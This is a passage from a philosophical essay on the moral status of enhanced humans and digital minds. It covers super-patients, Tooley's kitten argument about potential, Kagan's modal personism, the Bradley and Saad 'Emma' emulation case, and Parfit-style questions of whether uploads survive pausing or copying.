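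Followers of Peter Singer would reject Kagan's weights. They think a given pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that we should save a human before a mouse because the human has more at stake. On this view, there would be no super-patients. But *The Perils of Post-Persons* (Sparrow 2012) argues that views based on interests easily lead to beings with stronger claims than ours, such as beings that live for hundreds of centuries or enjoy pleasures we can't imagine. The neighbour would still lose out to such a being in a conflict, even if philosophers said it had more at stake rather than a higher status.

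If moral status rose steadily with the ability to reason, murdering a judge would be worse than murdering someone who reasons less well. Agar avoids this unwelcome consequence with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities affects status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't affect it, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school. Students in an intermediate Spanish class all get the same lessons despite differences in ability, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all present humans could have equal status and still rank below a radically enhanced mind.

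A higher moral status for enhanced minds is harder to justify if enhancement is gradual. Suppose a family improves its children's reasoning slightly in each generation. At some point a daughter would have a higher status than her mother because of a difference no larger than those we ignore between neighbours. Buchanan can't rely heavily on this objection, because our ancestors must have crossed his own threshold between one generation and the next.

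McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals. He points out that most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop the murder of a very large number of others. Protection against killing therefore comes in degrees, so a being could have more of it than humans do. McMahan supposes that about 1,000 humans must be saved to justify killing one. He finds it plausible that saving only 900 supra-persons could justify killing one human, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only by saving 2,000 humans.

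McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But human self-awareness seems to have emerged when several animal capacities improved together, and it is not just a stronger version of something a sheep has. Further improvement might produce something equally new. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, or they might feel another being's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan proposes that such a capacity could create a second threshold of moral status, with everyone above it equal.

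The example of shared feeling is easier to assess. A being that felt its victims' pain would probably behave better than we do. But we don't think it is worse to murder a kind nurse than a cold one, so it isn't obvious why a greater capacity for morality should bring stronger protection. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing. He is more persuasive when he suspects that the alternative, a single threshold with all of us safely above it, is "too congenial to be true".

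Agar thinks we should expect trouble describing what super-patients, whom he calls post-persons, would have that we lack. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. Similarly, if a higher moral status depended on some form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the status. So our failure to imagine what a higher status would depend on is not evidence against it.

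Agar argues for a fourth moral status, above that of persons, by pointing to the three we know of: rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, which someone could in principle complete, and he thinks the unexplored range above human ability probably contains another status. He compares his argument with the search for intelligent life on other planets, but considers his own stronger because it starts from three cases rather than one inhabited planet.

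The astronomers have the stronger argument, because they already know from one inhabited planet that intelligent life is possible, while the existence of three statuses doesn't prove that a fourth is possible. Each of Agar's steps also comes with a new kind of capacity. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and humans can answer for their actions, unlike sheep. We can't tell from the number of steps whether there is another such capacity.

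Agar also proposes deferring to enhanced minds about moral status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But enhanced minds, unlike the mathematicians, would gain a great deal from their claim if they ranked themselves above us. McMahan's suspicion of conclusions that suit those who reach them applies to enhanced minds too, even if they are sincere.

### One enhanced mind or five humans

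In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer onto either of two tracks and will kill somebody whichever he chooses. Put the man with the implants on one track and five ordinary humans on the other. A simple way to compare the driver's options is to multiply three numbers:

badness = number killed × status weight × weight of each killing

On a threshold view like Buchanan's, everyone on the tracks has a status weight of 1. If killing any person also counts as 1, killing the man scores 1 and killing the five humans scores 5, so the driver should steer towards the man. On a graded view that gives the man a status weight of 10, killing him scores 10, so the driver should kill the five humans instead.

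The result depends on the weight of 10, and nobody has said how to measure it. The humans should be saved if the man's weight is below 5, but not if it is above 5. McMahan's figures suggest much smaller weights. If saving 900 supra-persons is worth as much as saving 1,000 humans, each supra-person counts for about 1.1 humans. If killing a supra-person is justified only by saving 2,000 humans instead of 1,000, the weight is 2. These numbers are only illustrations, and they come from cases of killing one to save many, but they show that someone can believe in super-patients and still agree with Buchanan about the tram.

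Buchanan's verdict also depends on the assumption that killing any person counts the same, however much that person loses. The driver might instead count the good years each victim would lose, 400 for the man and 40 for each of the others.

| | Every killing counts the same | Killings count by good years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status | 1 against 5: kill the enhanced man | 400 against 200: kill the five humans |
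| Status weight of 10 for the man | 10 against 5: kill the five humans | 4,000 against 200: kill the five humans |

Equal status saves the five only if the driver also ignores how much each would lose by dying. Buchanan's ceiling therefore protects ordinary humans less than it seems to, since a being with no higher status than theirs could still lose more than the five combined. The respect view protects the five through its idea that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever future each had ahead. Someone could accept that idea and still refuse to add up the deaths. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers alone give us no reason to save the larger group, so a driver who agreed with him might toss a coin.

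### What would happen to ordinary humans

A tram accident is an emergency in which somebody has to die. Agar fears that super-patients could also justifiably kill humans outside emergencies, just to gain something. He calls these cases "supreme opportunities". Humans already treat animals this way, eating sheep for the taste and giving monkeys lethal diseases to find treatments for people. If super-patients descended from humans and had illnesses of their own, ordinary humans might be the ideal subjects for their experiments.

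At present, researchers may not kill one human to cure others, however many would benefit. Agar sees two possible explanations. One is that humans are protected because they can reason, so they would keep this protection even if super-patients, who would have a higher status, came to exist. The other is that humans are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true once there were super-patients. He prefers the second explanation because higher beings seem entitled to use lower ones in all other cases, such as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

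On that explanation, killing the neighbour would become a candidate for good medical practice if a signal arrived tomorrow from super-patients on a distant planet who could cure a disease if we killed him and sent them data about his brain. This would be so even though nothing about him had changed. His protection seems much more likely to depend on what he is like. Agar's evidence from animals is also weak, because many of the practices he cites may be morally wrong. McMahan, for example, thinks people who kill animals for meat do it for a trivial gain in pleasure.

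A higher status would then give enhanced minds some advantage in extreme cases but no general licence to use humans, roughly as McMahan's numbers suggest. Agar replies that the known gaps in status make a large difference to everyday treatment, so a gap between enhanced minds and humans probably would too. But the neighbour, unlike a monkey, can ask an experimenter to justify himself. Sparrow doubts that this would save him, because beings that lived for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies who can't hold a thought long enough to reason. They would be mistaken, though, if the neighbour could understand their reasons and give his own.

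Humans could also lose out without anyone killing them. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would give every resource to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 percent of resources. If digital minds made the world rich enough, humans might find this at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, and the utilitarian would give up almost nothing. The main difficulty would be making the deal last once humans were a small and slow minority.

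### Whether to create such beings

Agar concludes that we shouldn't create super-patients. He assumes that they would behave perfectly, taking from humans only what morality allowed. Humans would then have no grounds to complain about how they were treated, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings whose needs came before theirs. Nobody has a duty to create such needs, so it is better to avoid them. Agar doesn't claim to be certain that any of this would happen, but he thinks a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is enough reason not to create super-patients, as it is enough reason to act on climate change.

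Agar doubts that humans would get anything in return, again because of how humans treat animals. Monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would give a monkey the resulting treatment ahead of a human patient. Douglas (2012) replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that this comparison overlooks Agar's own assumption that super-patients never mistreat anyone, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. The fair comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans always treated animals as they should, and those monkeys might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

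Douglas also argues that the harm might be worth it. He imagines a godlike observer of a world that contains every present animal except humans. Adding humans would make life worse for the other animals but would also add many rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer should leave humans out, and super-patients might have richer lives still. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) grants that super-patients are possible but makes the related objection that Agar's argument favours ordinary humans.

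The observer's position is easier than ours, because he risks only the animals' safety and has made them no promises. A government that created super-patients would endanger its own citizens for the benefit of beings who didn't yet exist. Most people think existing citizens have a stronger claim on their government than possible ones. Shulman and Bostrom warn against taking this too far, since someone who gave no weight to future people would have no reason to limit climate change for their sake. But a government can care about future lives without owing anyone the chance to be created.

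Douglas adds that if we enhanced existing humans instead of making new beings, the people enhanced would benefit, provided they survived the change, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify than before. Agar's argument gives little reason against offering the enhancement to everybody, since few ordinary humans might be left to be harmed by it.

So the possibility of super-patients doesn't mean that creating them would be wrong. A better reason for caution, given by Sparrow, is that real super-patients might not behave as well as the ones Agar imagines. Humans mistreat animals whose suffering they know matters, and even exploit apes that have a fair claim to be persons. A much more powerful species could do the same to us, whether or not it had a higher moral status.

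### Enhancement that lowers status

Enhancement can also remove capacities. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagined uploads that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, because it does each job better, until nobody conscious is left. McMahan allows that a badly impaired supra-person might have a mind just like an ordinary adult human's. A more severe impairment could presumably leave a supra-person with lesser capacities than an ordinary adult's.

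Suppose the man with the implants works for a firm that sells advice, and an engineer finds that thinking about himself slows him by a tenth. The firm pays him to have this ability permanently removed. Afterwards he handles 1,100 conversations at once and still enjoys music, but he can no longer form the thought "I said that" or consider his own future. By Locke's definition he is no longer a person. On Buchanan's view he has probably fallen below the threshold too, since it is hard to answer for an action without recognising it as one's own. He would then have roughly as much protection as a dog, even though he would outperform every human in the building.

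If the engineer instead removed his ability to feel pleasure and pain, he might resemble one of Chalmers's Vulcans. If he lost all conscious experience, he would be like the planner that feels nothing, and his moral status would be just as disputed. His clients would notice no difference in either case.

These examples are hard to place on a single scale of capacity. The man became faster but less self-aware, so someone who holds a graded view must decide how much the gain in speed makes up for the lost self-awareness before assigning him a weight of 10 or one-tenth. A threshold view requires less calculation, but it needs a better test than performance at work.

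Making a mind harder to hurt through enhancement would not lower its moral status. A man with ten backup organs has less need of a law against stabbing, but if a knife did kill him, he would be wronged as much as anyone else. Similarly, a bulletproof vest doesn't make it less wrong to shoot the person wearing it.

It also matters whether the loss is permanent. If the man's self-awareness switched off at nine in the morning and came back at five in the afternoon, he would be more like someone asleep than like a dog, and killing him at noon would still be murder. A firm that plans to delete him later therefore has a reason to make the loss permanent. Even if he agreed to the change for the money, that would not mean he had agreed to become something the firm could delete.

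## Whether a mind is protected for what it could become

A man who loses his self-awareness at nine in the morning and regains it at five cannot, at noon, think about his own future. Neither can a newborn baby, and nearly everyone thinks that killing either of them would be murder. The man may be protected because he was a person that morning, but the baby has never been one. If the baby is still protected as a person would be, the reason may be what it will become. Engineers who build a mind in stages would have to ask whether the same reason protects its unfinished versions.

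"Potential" is a slippery word here, because people use it for at least four different things.

| Meaning | Human example | Digital example |
|---|---|---|
| What a being will become if left alone | A newborn baby, who will learn to talk and reason | An emulated baby growing up in a virtual nursery |
| What others could make it into | A child with a severe cognitive disability that a future gene therapy could cure | An emulated mouse whose brain model engineers could enlarge to human size |
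| A capacity it has but is not using | A sleeping accountant, who can still add | An upload asleep during its simulated night |
| What it might have been | A man who suffered a brain injury before birth and will never reason | An upload that a scanning fault left with the abilities of a mouse |

The accountant can already add, so we can say he has the ability without appealing to his future. The injured man has no potential in the ordinary sense, because he can no longer gain the ability. The main dispute is about beings like the baby and the emulated mouse.

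"Left alone" here means "given ordinary care", since a baby literally left alone dies within days, and a child who never heard anyone speak would not learn to talk. For an emulated baby, ordinary care would include electricity and things to see and hear. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), calls an infant's potential intrinsic. He says an animal that scientists could turn into a person has only extrinsic potential, because the change would need substantial outside help. He thinks this is a difference of degree, and he is probably right, since the baby needs a good deal of help too.

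### The case for counting potential

Marquis argued that the overwhelming majority of deliberate abortions are seriously immoral. In his view, killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future. This applies to a fetus whether or not it is a person, since the years ahead would be its own. If an emulated baby would live through its later years in the same way, those years would be its own too.

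Shelly Kagan gives potential a smaller role. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, gives the example of a baby who can feel but cannot yet read a novel, and whose potential to do so raises its moral status. But potential can only raise the status of a being that already has some, and a being has moral status only if it can feel pleasure and pain or has at least minimal preferences about how its life goes. An embryo meets neither condition, so its potential gives it no moral status.

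Potential then works like a multiplier. If a baby's present abilities gave it a status of 0.2 and its potential tripled that, its status would be 0.6. An embryo has no present abilities, so its status would still be 0 after tripling. Kagan gives no such figures, but they illustrate how he differs from Marquis, who would protect the embryo as well.

Kagan needs this part of his theory because he bases status on mental capacities. Lloyd (2021) points out in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that without it, newborn babies would rank with the lower animals. But most people think killing one newborn and using its organs to save several others is as wrong as doing this to an adult.

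### Tooley's kitten

Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) makes the best-known case against protecting a being for its potential. He says that a being has a property potentially if it will come to have it in the normal course of its development. He thinks opponents of abortion rely on the principle that if some property gives adult humans a right to life, anything that potentially has that property already has the right. The principle is convenient because its defenders don't have to say what the property is. Someone defending an unfinished emulation could also use it without deciding whether reason, self-awareness or something else makes a being a person.

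Tooley imagines a chemical that, when injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat with all the mental abilities of an adult human. His argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A cat that had grown up in this way would have as serious a right to life as an adult human.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it instead.
3. If it is not seriously wrong to refrain from starting a process, it is not seriously wrong to stop that process before it produces its result.
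4. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that someone had injected by accident, as long as it had not yet developed the new abilities.
5. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus, and it makes no difference that the kitten acquired its potential later.
6. So if it is seriously wrong to kill a fetus, the reason cannot be the fetus's potential.

Step 3 applies what Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle. He holds that it applies only when the motives are the same in both cases and acting takes very little effort. Starting or stopping the process must also have no other consequences, and the process must matter morally only for its result.

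The argument also applies to software. Suppose an operator has no duty to install an update that would turn an emulated mouse into a person over a month. If he installed it by mistake and noticed on the tenth day, he could permissibly delete the mouse, and this would be no worse than deleting it before the update.

Some opponents of abortion think the kitten example doesn't count against their view. According to an article in Public Discourse, an online journal, a fetus is an actual person from the beginning because it is a human being, so its rights needn't come from its potential. But this answer abandons the appeal to potential, and it gives no reason to protect an emulation, which isn't a human being.

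Someone who thinks potential gives a being a right to life could reject the second premise and say that every kitten would gain that right once the chemical existed. Tooley finds that hard to believe, and the view is even harder to accept for software. Programmers can turn any program into any other by rewriting enough of it, so every spreadsheet program would have the same protection as the most advanced mind that anyone knew how to build.

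It is better to reject the symmetry principle. Tooley supports it with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Shooting Smith seems as bad as seeing that a bomb is about to kill him and gladly keeping quiet. But Smith is a person in both versions and loses the same life. The kittens do not stand to lose the same future, because only an injected kitten was going to have a human kind of future, and killing it takes that future away.

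An uncle has no duty to open a savings account for his niece, but if he opens one in her name, to pay out when she turns 18, he may not empty it the day before. Tooley could reply that the money was already hers, so emptying the account does more than stop a payment. That is true, but someone who thinks potential matters morally also thinks the injected kitten's future already belongs to the kitten. Whether the symmetry principle applies therefore depends on whether that future is already the kitten's, which is what the two sides dispute.

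Rejecting the principle would make it worse to kill a kitten an hour after an accidental injection than to kill its uninjected sister, even though the two would feel and behave alike. That seems acceptable if the difference in wrongness is modest. On McMahan's earlier view, which discounts future goods by the strength of a being's ties to them, the kitten would lose only a little of what a human adult loses by dying.

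Keeping the principle has a consequence that is harder to accept. Tooley thinks that a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. Newborn babies don't meet this condition, so he suggests permitting infanticide for a short period after birth, such as a week. Most people would take this as evidence that the argument contains a mistake.

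He also distinguishes a thing's value from its rights. A company may refuse to wipe a half-finished emulation because the finished version will earn a fortune. The emulation's potential gives the company a reason to keep it, but that reason has nothing to do with what anyone owes the emulation.

### From a boulder to a boxed mind

Without the symmetry principle, a defender of potential can protect the injected kitten and not the uninjected one. But many unfinished programs would fall between the two, because they need some outside help to become a mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI with a high potential to gain superhuman abilities and influence may have extra moral claims. They add that the potential to become a supermind could plausibly raise a being's status by more than a baby's potential does. They then compare five things, which have more potential the further down the list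 they come:

- a large boulder that engineers have the technology to turn into a superintelligence
- a program that would become a superintelligence if somebody gave it enormously more computing power
- a program that would need a smaller increase
- a program held back only by an arbitrary safety limit, which somebody could remove
- a finished AI confined to a limited virtual world

The boulder has no potential in the relevant sense, because it would supply only the atoms and the engineers would supply everything that made the result a mind. The programs that need more computing power already contain the right method, and the program with the safety limit also has the hardware.

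The confined AI doesn't really belong on the list if the question is whom it is wrong to kill. It can already reason, and like a prisoner it lacks only the freedom to use its abilities outside, so its protection against deletion should depend on the mind it has now. Bostrom and Shulman presumably include it because they care about influence as well as ability.

Bostrom and Shulman say that potential depends on technical feasibility and also on "default" outcomes, real-world probabilities, counterfactual closeness (how little would have to be different for the change to happen), or some combination of these. The last three criteria can conflict. Suppose program A needs a thousand times its present computing power, and its owner has bought the chips, which will switch on automatically next week. Program B only needs someone to lift a safety limit, but a strictly enforced law forbids it.

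| Criterion | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | Becomes a superintelligence next week | Stays as it is |
| Probability of becoming one | Perhaps 95 percent | Perhaps 1 percent |
| Counterfactual closeness | Distant: a thousand times more hardware | Close: one changed setting |

A has more potential when judged by default outcome or by probability. Bostrom and Shulman rank B higher, which in this case matches only the closeness criterion. They give no rule for combining the criteria.

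It makes more sense to measure a program's closeness to a later mind by how much of that mind's organisation the program would supply than by how many keystrokes the change would take. The program with the safety limit would supply nearly all of it. The spreadsheet would supply none, even though an operator could replace it with an upload by typing one command.

An owner could exploit the other two criteria. Suppose a half-developed emulation would become a person by Sunday, but its owner sets a timer to delete it on Friday. By default it will now never become a person, and its chance of becoming one is close to zero. By either criterion, the owner has removed its potential just by deciding to kill it. But his own plan doesn't excuse him, just as the deletion date didn't excuse the company that made a mind to do a week's accounts.

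The obvious fix is to ask what the emulation would become without the planned deletion. This deals with the timer, but it's unclear which of the owner's other decisions we should also ignore. Suppose a program needs a thousand times more computing power, and its owner has decided not to buy it. If we ignore that decision too, the program has a great deal of potential, and if we keep ignoring decisions, eventually the boulder does as well.

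Distinguishing between blocking a development and failing to contribute to it resolves most of these cases. A timer or a safety limit blocks a program's development, while an owner who refuses to buy chips only fails to contribute. If parents gave a child a daily drug that stopped its brain from growing, the child would still have the potential to grow up, and a program with a removable limit seems to be in the same position. Anyone who uses this distinction has to reject Tooley's symmetry principle, which treats stopping a process and never starting it as morally equal.

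An owner who stops paying for electricity withdraws help, but he also ends whatever was developing on the server, so it is hard to say whether he kills it or lets it die. Parents who stop feeding their baby also withdraw help, but if it dies they are guilty of killing it, because they were responsible for feeding it. Someone who starts a mind running seems to take on a similar responsibility, at least if he knows that nobody else will pay for the power.

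### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that making an AI system safe could seriously wrong it, if it can be wronged. They describe a mind that becomes a person by stages. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across all those brains, so she is not an upload of any one person.

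Emma starts out as an incoherent composite. It would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires, and nobody is sure whether she can be conscious, though her resemblance to a human brain suggests she can. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she plausibly has fragmentary sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts. After about another million years of trial and error, she thinks coherently, and her abilities come to match or exceed those of a normal adult.

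These stages need not take much calendar time. OpenMind later trains Emma for about 10 million subjective years in just under two years, more than five million times human speed. If it ran the early stages equally fast, she could go from composite to coherent thinker in about a year.

Suppose OpenMind deletes her somewhere along the way. The table shows where each account would begin to object.

| Account | Where deletion begins to be wrong |
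|---|---|
| Lost future | The composite stage, if the composite would itself have become the later Emma |
| Time-relative interests | The dreamlike stage, only slightly at first, and more as her thoughts connect |
| Kagan's view of potential | The dreamlike stage, with a higher status because of what she could become |
| Lost abilities | The dreamlike stage, if she controls any of her thoughts |
| Wish to live | Probably the coherent stage, when she can want to go on |
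| Tooley's requirement of a concept of self | Probably the coherent stage |
| Respect for persons | The coherent stage |

If the composite turned out to be conscious, these answers would name the composite stage instead of the dreamlike stage. A human in psychosis is a poor model for dreamlike Emma, because the patient usually had a settled idea of himself before falling ill, and Emma has never had one.

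It is doubtful that the composite has the later Emma's future. An embryo in the womb builds its own brain, but OpenMind's engineers have to find the right settings for Emma by trial and error. If they stopped, she might stay incoherent forever. She resembles a kitten that needs a long course of injections and has had only the first. Any one version may also be unlikely to survive. If the engineers kept one version in a thousand, each would have a 0.1 percent chance of becoming the finished Emma.

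McMahan has a further reason to deny that the composite loses anything. He thinks that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, so nothing without that capacity can later become one of us. On his view, if the composite cannot be conscious, Emma begins to exist only when consciousness appears. Someone who deletes the composite before then prevents her from existing but doesn't kill her.

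Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongfully destroys many distinct persons, because it routinely deletes whole copies of Emma, leaving nothing of them. They expect the company to plead self-defence, since an unsafe emulation could endanger humanity. They reply that many deletions happen in the incoherent and dreamlike stages, when Emma is no threat. Even when she can think clearly, they argue, she poses no immediate threat, and deleting her is like assassinating innocent scientists whose skills might someday lead to a catastrophe. If Emma is more dangerous than the scientists, that is because OpenMind knowingly created the danger.

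This is a convincing answer to OpenMind's plea about the coherent Emmas, but it proves less about the composite. If the composite threatened nobody, self-defence can't excuse deleting it. But Bradley and Saad doubt that the composite had beliefs or desires, so deleting it may not have needed an excuse. They note that on Nagel's account of death, Emma's death would be much worse than a typical human's if she could live indefinitely and nobody otherwise mistreated her. That supports their charge only for versions of Emma that would have had such a life.

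OpenMind might argue instead that its other mistreatment of Emma made her life worse than death. Bradley and Saad consider this the company's most promising defence against the charge of wrongful destruction. But OpenMind can't use this defence and also claim to have treated her well.

Bradley and Saad also accuse OpenMind of stunting Emma, because it lets her abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any gain that exceeds its limit. This complaint better supports the view that potential matters. Suppose OpenMind had instead kept her permanently at the dreamlike stage, with pleasant dreams. Parents who gave a contented baby a drug that kept it an infant for life would do it a terrible wrong. The baby's present abilities can't explain why, since the drug leaves them as they are, so what the baby would otherwise have become must matter.

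Emma's case is less clear than the baby's, because she develops only as long as engineers keep adjusting her. But if she is already conscious and depends on them, stopping her development seems wrong for much the same reason. The example suggests that potential matters once a conscious being has it, which fits Kagan's view better than a view that protects the composite whether or not it feels anything.

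### A scan that nobody has run

Before OpenMind starts Emma for the first time, she is only a file on a disk. Deleting the file might be like killing a sleeping person, destroying an embryo or burning a set of instructions.

A sleeping person is a poor comparison for this file. The sleeping accountant has a working brain that will wake him, and he had thoughts and plans before he went to bed. OpenMind made the file by averaging its volunteers' scans, so it does not store a mind that was ever awake.

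A mind stored as a file is more like a frozen embryo than an embryo in the womb, because it does nothing until somebody acts. But a thawed embryo stops being an embryo as it grows into a child. When a computer starts a mind from a file, the file stays on the disk unchanged, and the operator can use it again. If OpenMind started Emma's file on ten computers, ten minds would be running and none of them would be the file.

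That makes the file most like instructions, even though it is far more detailed than an embryo's genes. An advanced enough laboratory could use a genome printed on paper to help make a person, but burning the paper wouldn't kill anybody. McMahan's condition supports the same conclusion, because the file has no capacity for consciousness on its own. On his view, it could not become a person, though a computer could use it to make one.

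The file differs from a patient under deep anaesthesia, who isn't conscious either, because her own brain can produce consciousness again when the drug wears off, whereas the file needs a computer to do all the processing. It would also be strange to count deleting a file as killing someone. On that view, if OpenMind kept ten spare files for safety and later deleted nine, it would have killed nine people who had never had a thought.

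The scan of the woman who died is a harder case, because she did have thoughts and plans. Bostrom and Shulman propose that a human can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. If they are right, her last remaining scan is more like a coma patient than a recipe, even if nobody has ever run it. If the upload would be a new person with her memories, deleting the scan kills nobody, though it may break a promise to her. If she were still alive and well, deleting it would not end her life on either view. So an engineer can't judge a never-run scan from the file alone, and also has to know whether it came from somebody whose life it could continue.

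### What a mind might have been

An upload that lost its higher abilities to a scanning fault has no potential left to protect, but Kagan thinks its lost chance of being a person may still matter. He calls a being a modal person if it is not a person but could have been one. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argued that most people who rank humans above animals do so because they think being a modal person matters, and not simply because they favour their own species. He named this view modal personism and said he wasn't confident anyone could adequately defend it.

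Being a modal person comes in degrees. Lloyd compares a dog, Fido, with someone who suffers brain damage in a car accident. The accident victim would be a person today if one car had taken a different path. Fido would be a person only if scientists had already developed a therapy that gave dogs advanced minds, or if his genes had been very different. The victim has a higher status than Fido because he came much closer to being a person today.

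Kagan adds two limits. What a being might have been can raise its status only if it already has some status, and the same limit applies to potential. Only better possibilities count, so a brilliant dog doesn't lose status just because it could easily have been an ordinary one. Even then, the raised status may be lower than a person's. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan accepts that humans with severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other people, and says most of us would at first find this hard to accept.

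DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares a modal person, someone who could have become a person but never did, to an American football kicker who narrowly misses a field goal. Fans may regret a near miss more than a wild one, but the team gets no points for either. Similarly, we can regret that someone never became a person without thinking that the lost possibility raises his moral status. Kagan could answer that moral status needn't work like scoring in football, but he would still have to explain why a lost possibility should affect it.

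Lloyd considers the possible explanation that bad luck shouldn't be able to take away nearly all of somebody's status. He replies by comparing two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before her birth, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but this gives her no better claim to help, since both are badly off through no fault of their own. Lloyd adds that if bad luck can't greatly lower a being's status, it is unclear why good luck should be able to raise the status of a dog born with a human's mind.

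He also suspects that near misses mislead us because they feel worse. Suppose Bill Gates hands out $100 bills at an office while one employee is out buying coffee. She will probably be more annoyed than if he had never come. But if she is so calm that she doesn't mind, she seems no worse off for missing him.

New technology makes the view stranger. DeGrazia and McMahan point out that if scientists could turn dogs into persons, ordinary dogs would be beings that could have been persons. The scientists' work might then raise the status of ordinary dogs without changing anything about them. Emulated mice would be affected sooner, since a company could send a million of them an update overnight that turned them into persons. A mouse that missed the update because of a network fault would have come very close to becoming a person. By Kagan's measure, it would outrank a mouse with the same feelings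 whose owner had never heard of the update.

McMahan also objects that Kagan's first definition of the category left out beings that can still become persons. If it matters that somebody could once have been a person, McMahan argues, it should matter at least as much that somebody can still become one. That would give a mature fetus a higher status than a severely impaired adult with similar abilities, and a late abortion might be worse than killing that adult. He expects most people to find this very hard to accept.

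Later papers have not given the view a secure foundation. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that defenders of the view can support it with more than brute intuition. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends what its author considers the best version of the view against several problems, then raises others that seem harder to solve.

Kagan's view does have one attractive consequence for digital minds. If OpenMind damaged the dreamlike Emma and permanently destroyed her potential to develop, it would still be true that she could have been a person. The company therefore couldn't reduce her moral status to that of an emulated mouse by damaging her before deleting her. But we can condemn the damage without Kagan's view, because Emma still had her potential when OpenMind damaged her.

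The view makes more difference when nobody is to blame, as with the upload that a scanning fault left with a mouse's abilities. Suppose an operator has room to keep either that upload or an emulated mouse with exactly the same feelings and desires, but not both. On Kagan's view, he has a reason to keep the upload. It is hard to see how he could justify that choice to the mouse, if the mouse could understand him.

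## What counts as killing a mind that can be paused, copied or rewritten

An operator with enough hardware to run only one of two minds may not have to kill either. He could save one to disk, switch it off, and restart it when he has more hardware. Nobody can do this with a human being, whose brain starts to decay within minutes without blood flow. Ordinary deaths rarely require us to decide what killing is, but we would have to decide that to say whether the operator has killed the mind on the disk.

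When a human being dies, three things happen at almost the same time. In software they can happen separately.

- A mind *stops* when nothing is running it any more.
- A mind *dies* when it ceases to exist, so that nobody who lives later will be that individual.
- A mind is *lost for good* when the information needed to run it no longer exists anywhere.

Killing a mind means making it die. Surgeons who repair the aorta sometimes cool a patient until her brain shows no electrical activity, then warm her up again. Her mind stops, but she doesn't die. An upload could likewise be paused on a disk for a century without dying. If uploading doesn't preserve the person, the woman in the story died even though the scan kept her information. A disk fault could permanently destroy an upload's memories of the past year, though perhaps without killing anyone.

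### Four views of survival

An engineer can check whether a mind has stopped and whether its data still exist, but those checks alone don't show whether it has died, because that depends on what makes a later mind the same individual as an earlier one.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a scanner that destroys a traveller's brain and body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button that started the scan and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people would say that the traveller has reached Mars, and others that he is dead.

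On the bodily view, he is dead, because a person survives only as long as enough of his brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. This view can allow for gaps in existence. Parfit gives the example of a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf and is still the same watch when its owner gets it back.

On the psychological view, the traveller has arrived, because an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects the man on Earth with the man on Mars. Most versions also require that the chain not branch. If the machine built two replicas, they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be the man who left.

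Parfit thought we care too much about which answer is right. In his second story, a new scanner leaves the traveller's brain intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives another forty years. The replica is clearly someone else, since he feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. But he loves the traveller's wife, will help look after the children and can finish the traveller's book. Parfit argued that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival because, as in his case of the divided brain, what matters is that someone will continue the traveller's psychology, whether or not that person is him.

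The fourth view, branching identity, drops the rule against branching. On this view, if a stream of consciousness splits in two, the original person continues in both. Supporters point out that surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain, and she survives with the other half. If either half alone would have been enough for her to survive, it would be strange for her to cease to exist because both kept working.

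Critics object that the two later people aren't identical to each other, so they can't both be identical to the original. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* deals with such cases by distinguishing types from tokens. Two printed copies of a novel, for example, are two tokens of one type. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies.

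Each copy of an upload needs protection, even if other copies survive, because the individual copy is what can be hurt. If someone tortures one copy, that copy suffers, however many others are comfortable. A novel is different, because burning one copy causes no suffering and the novel survives in the others.

### Whether the woman survived her scan

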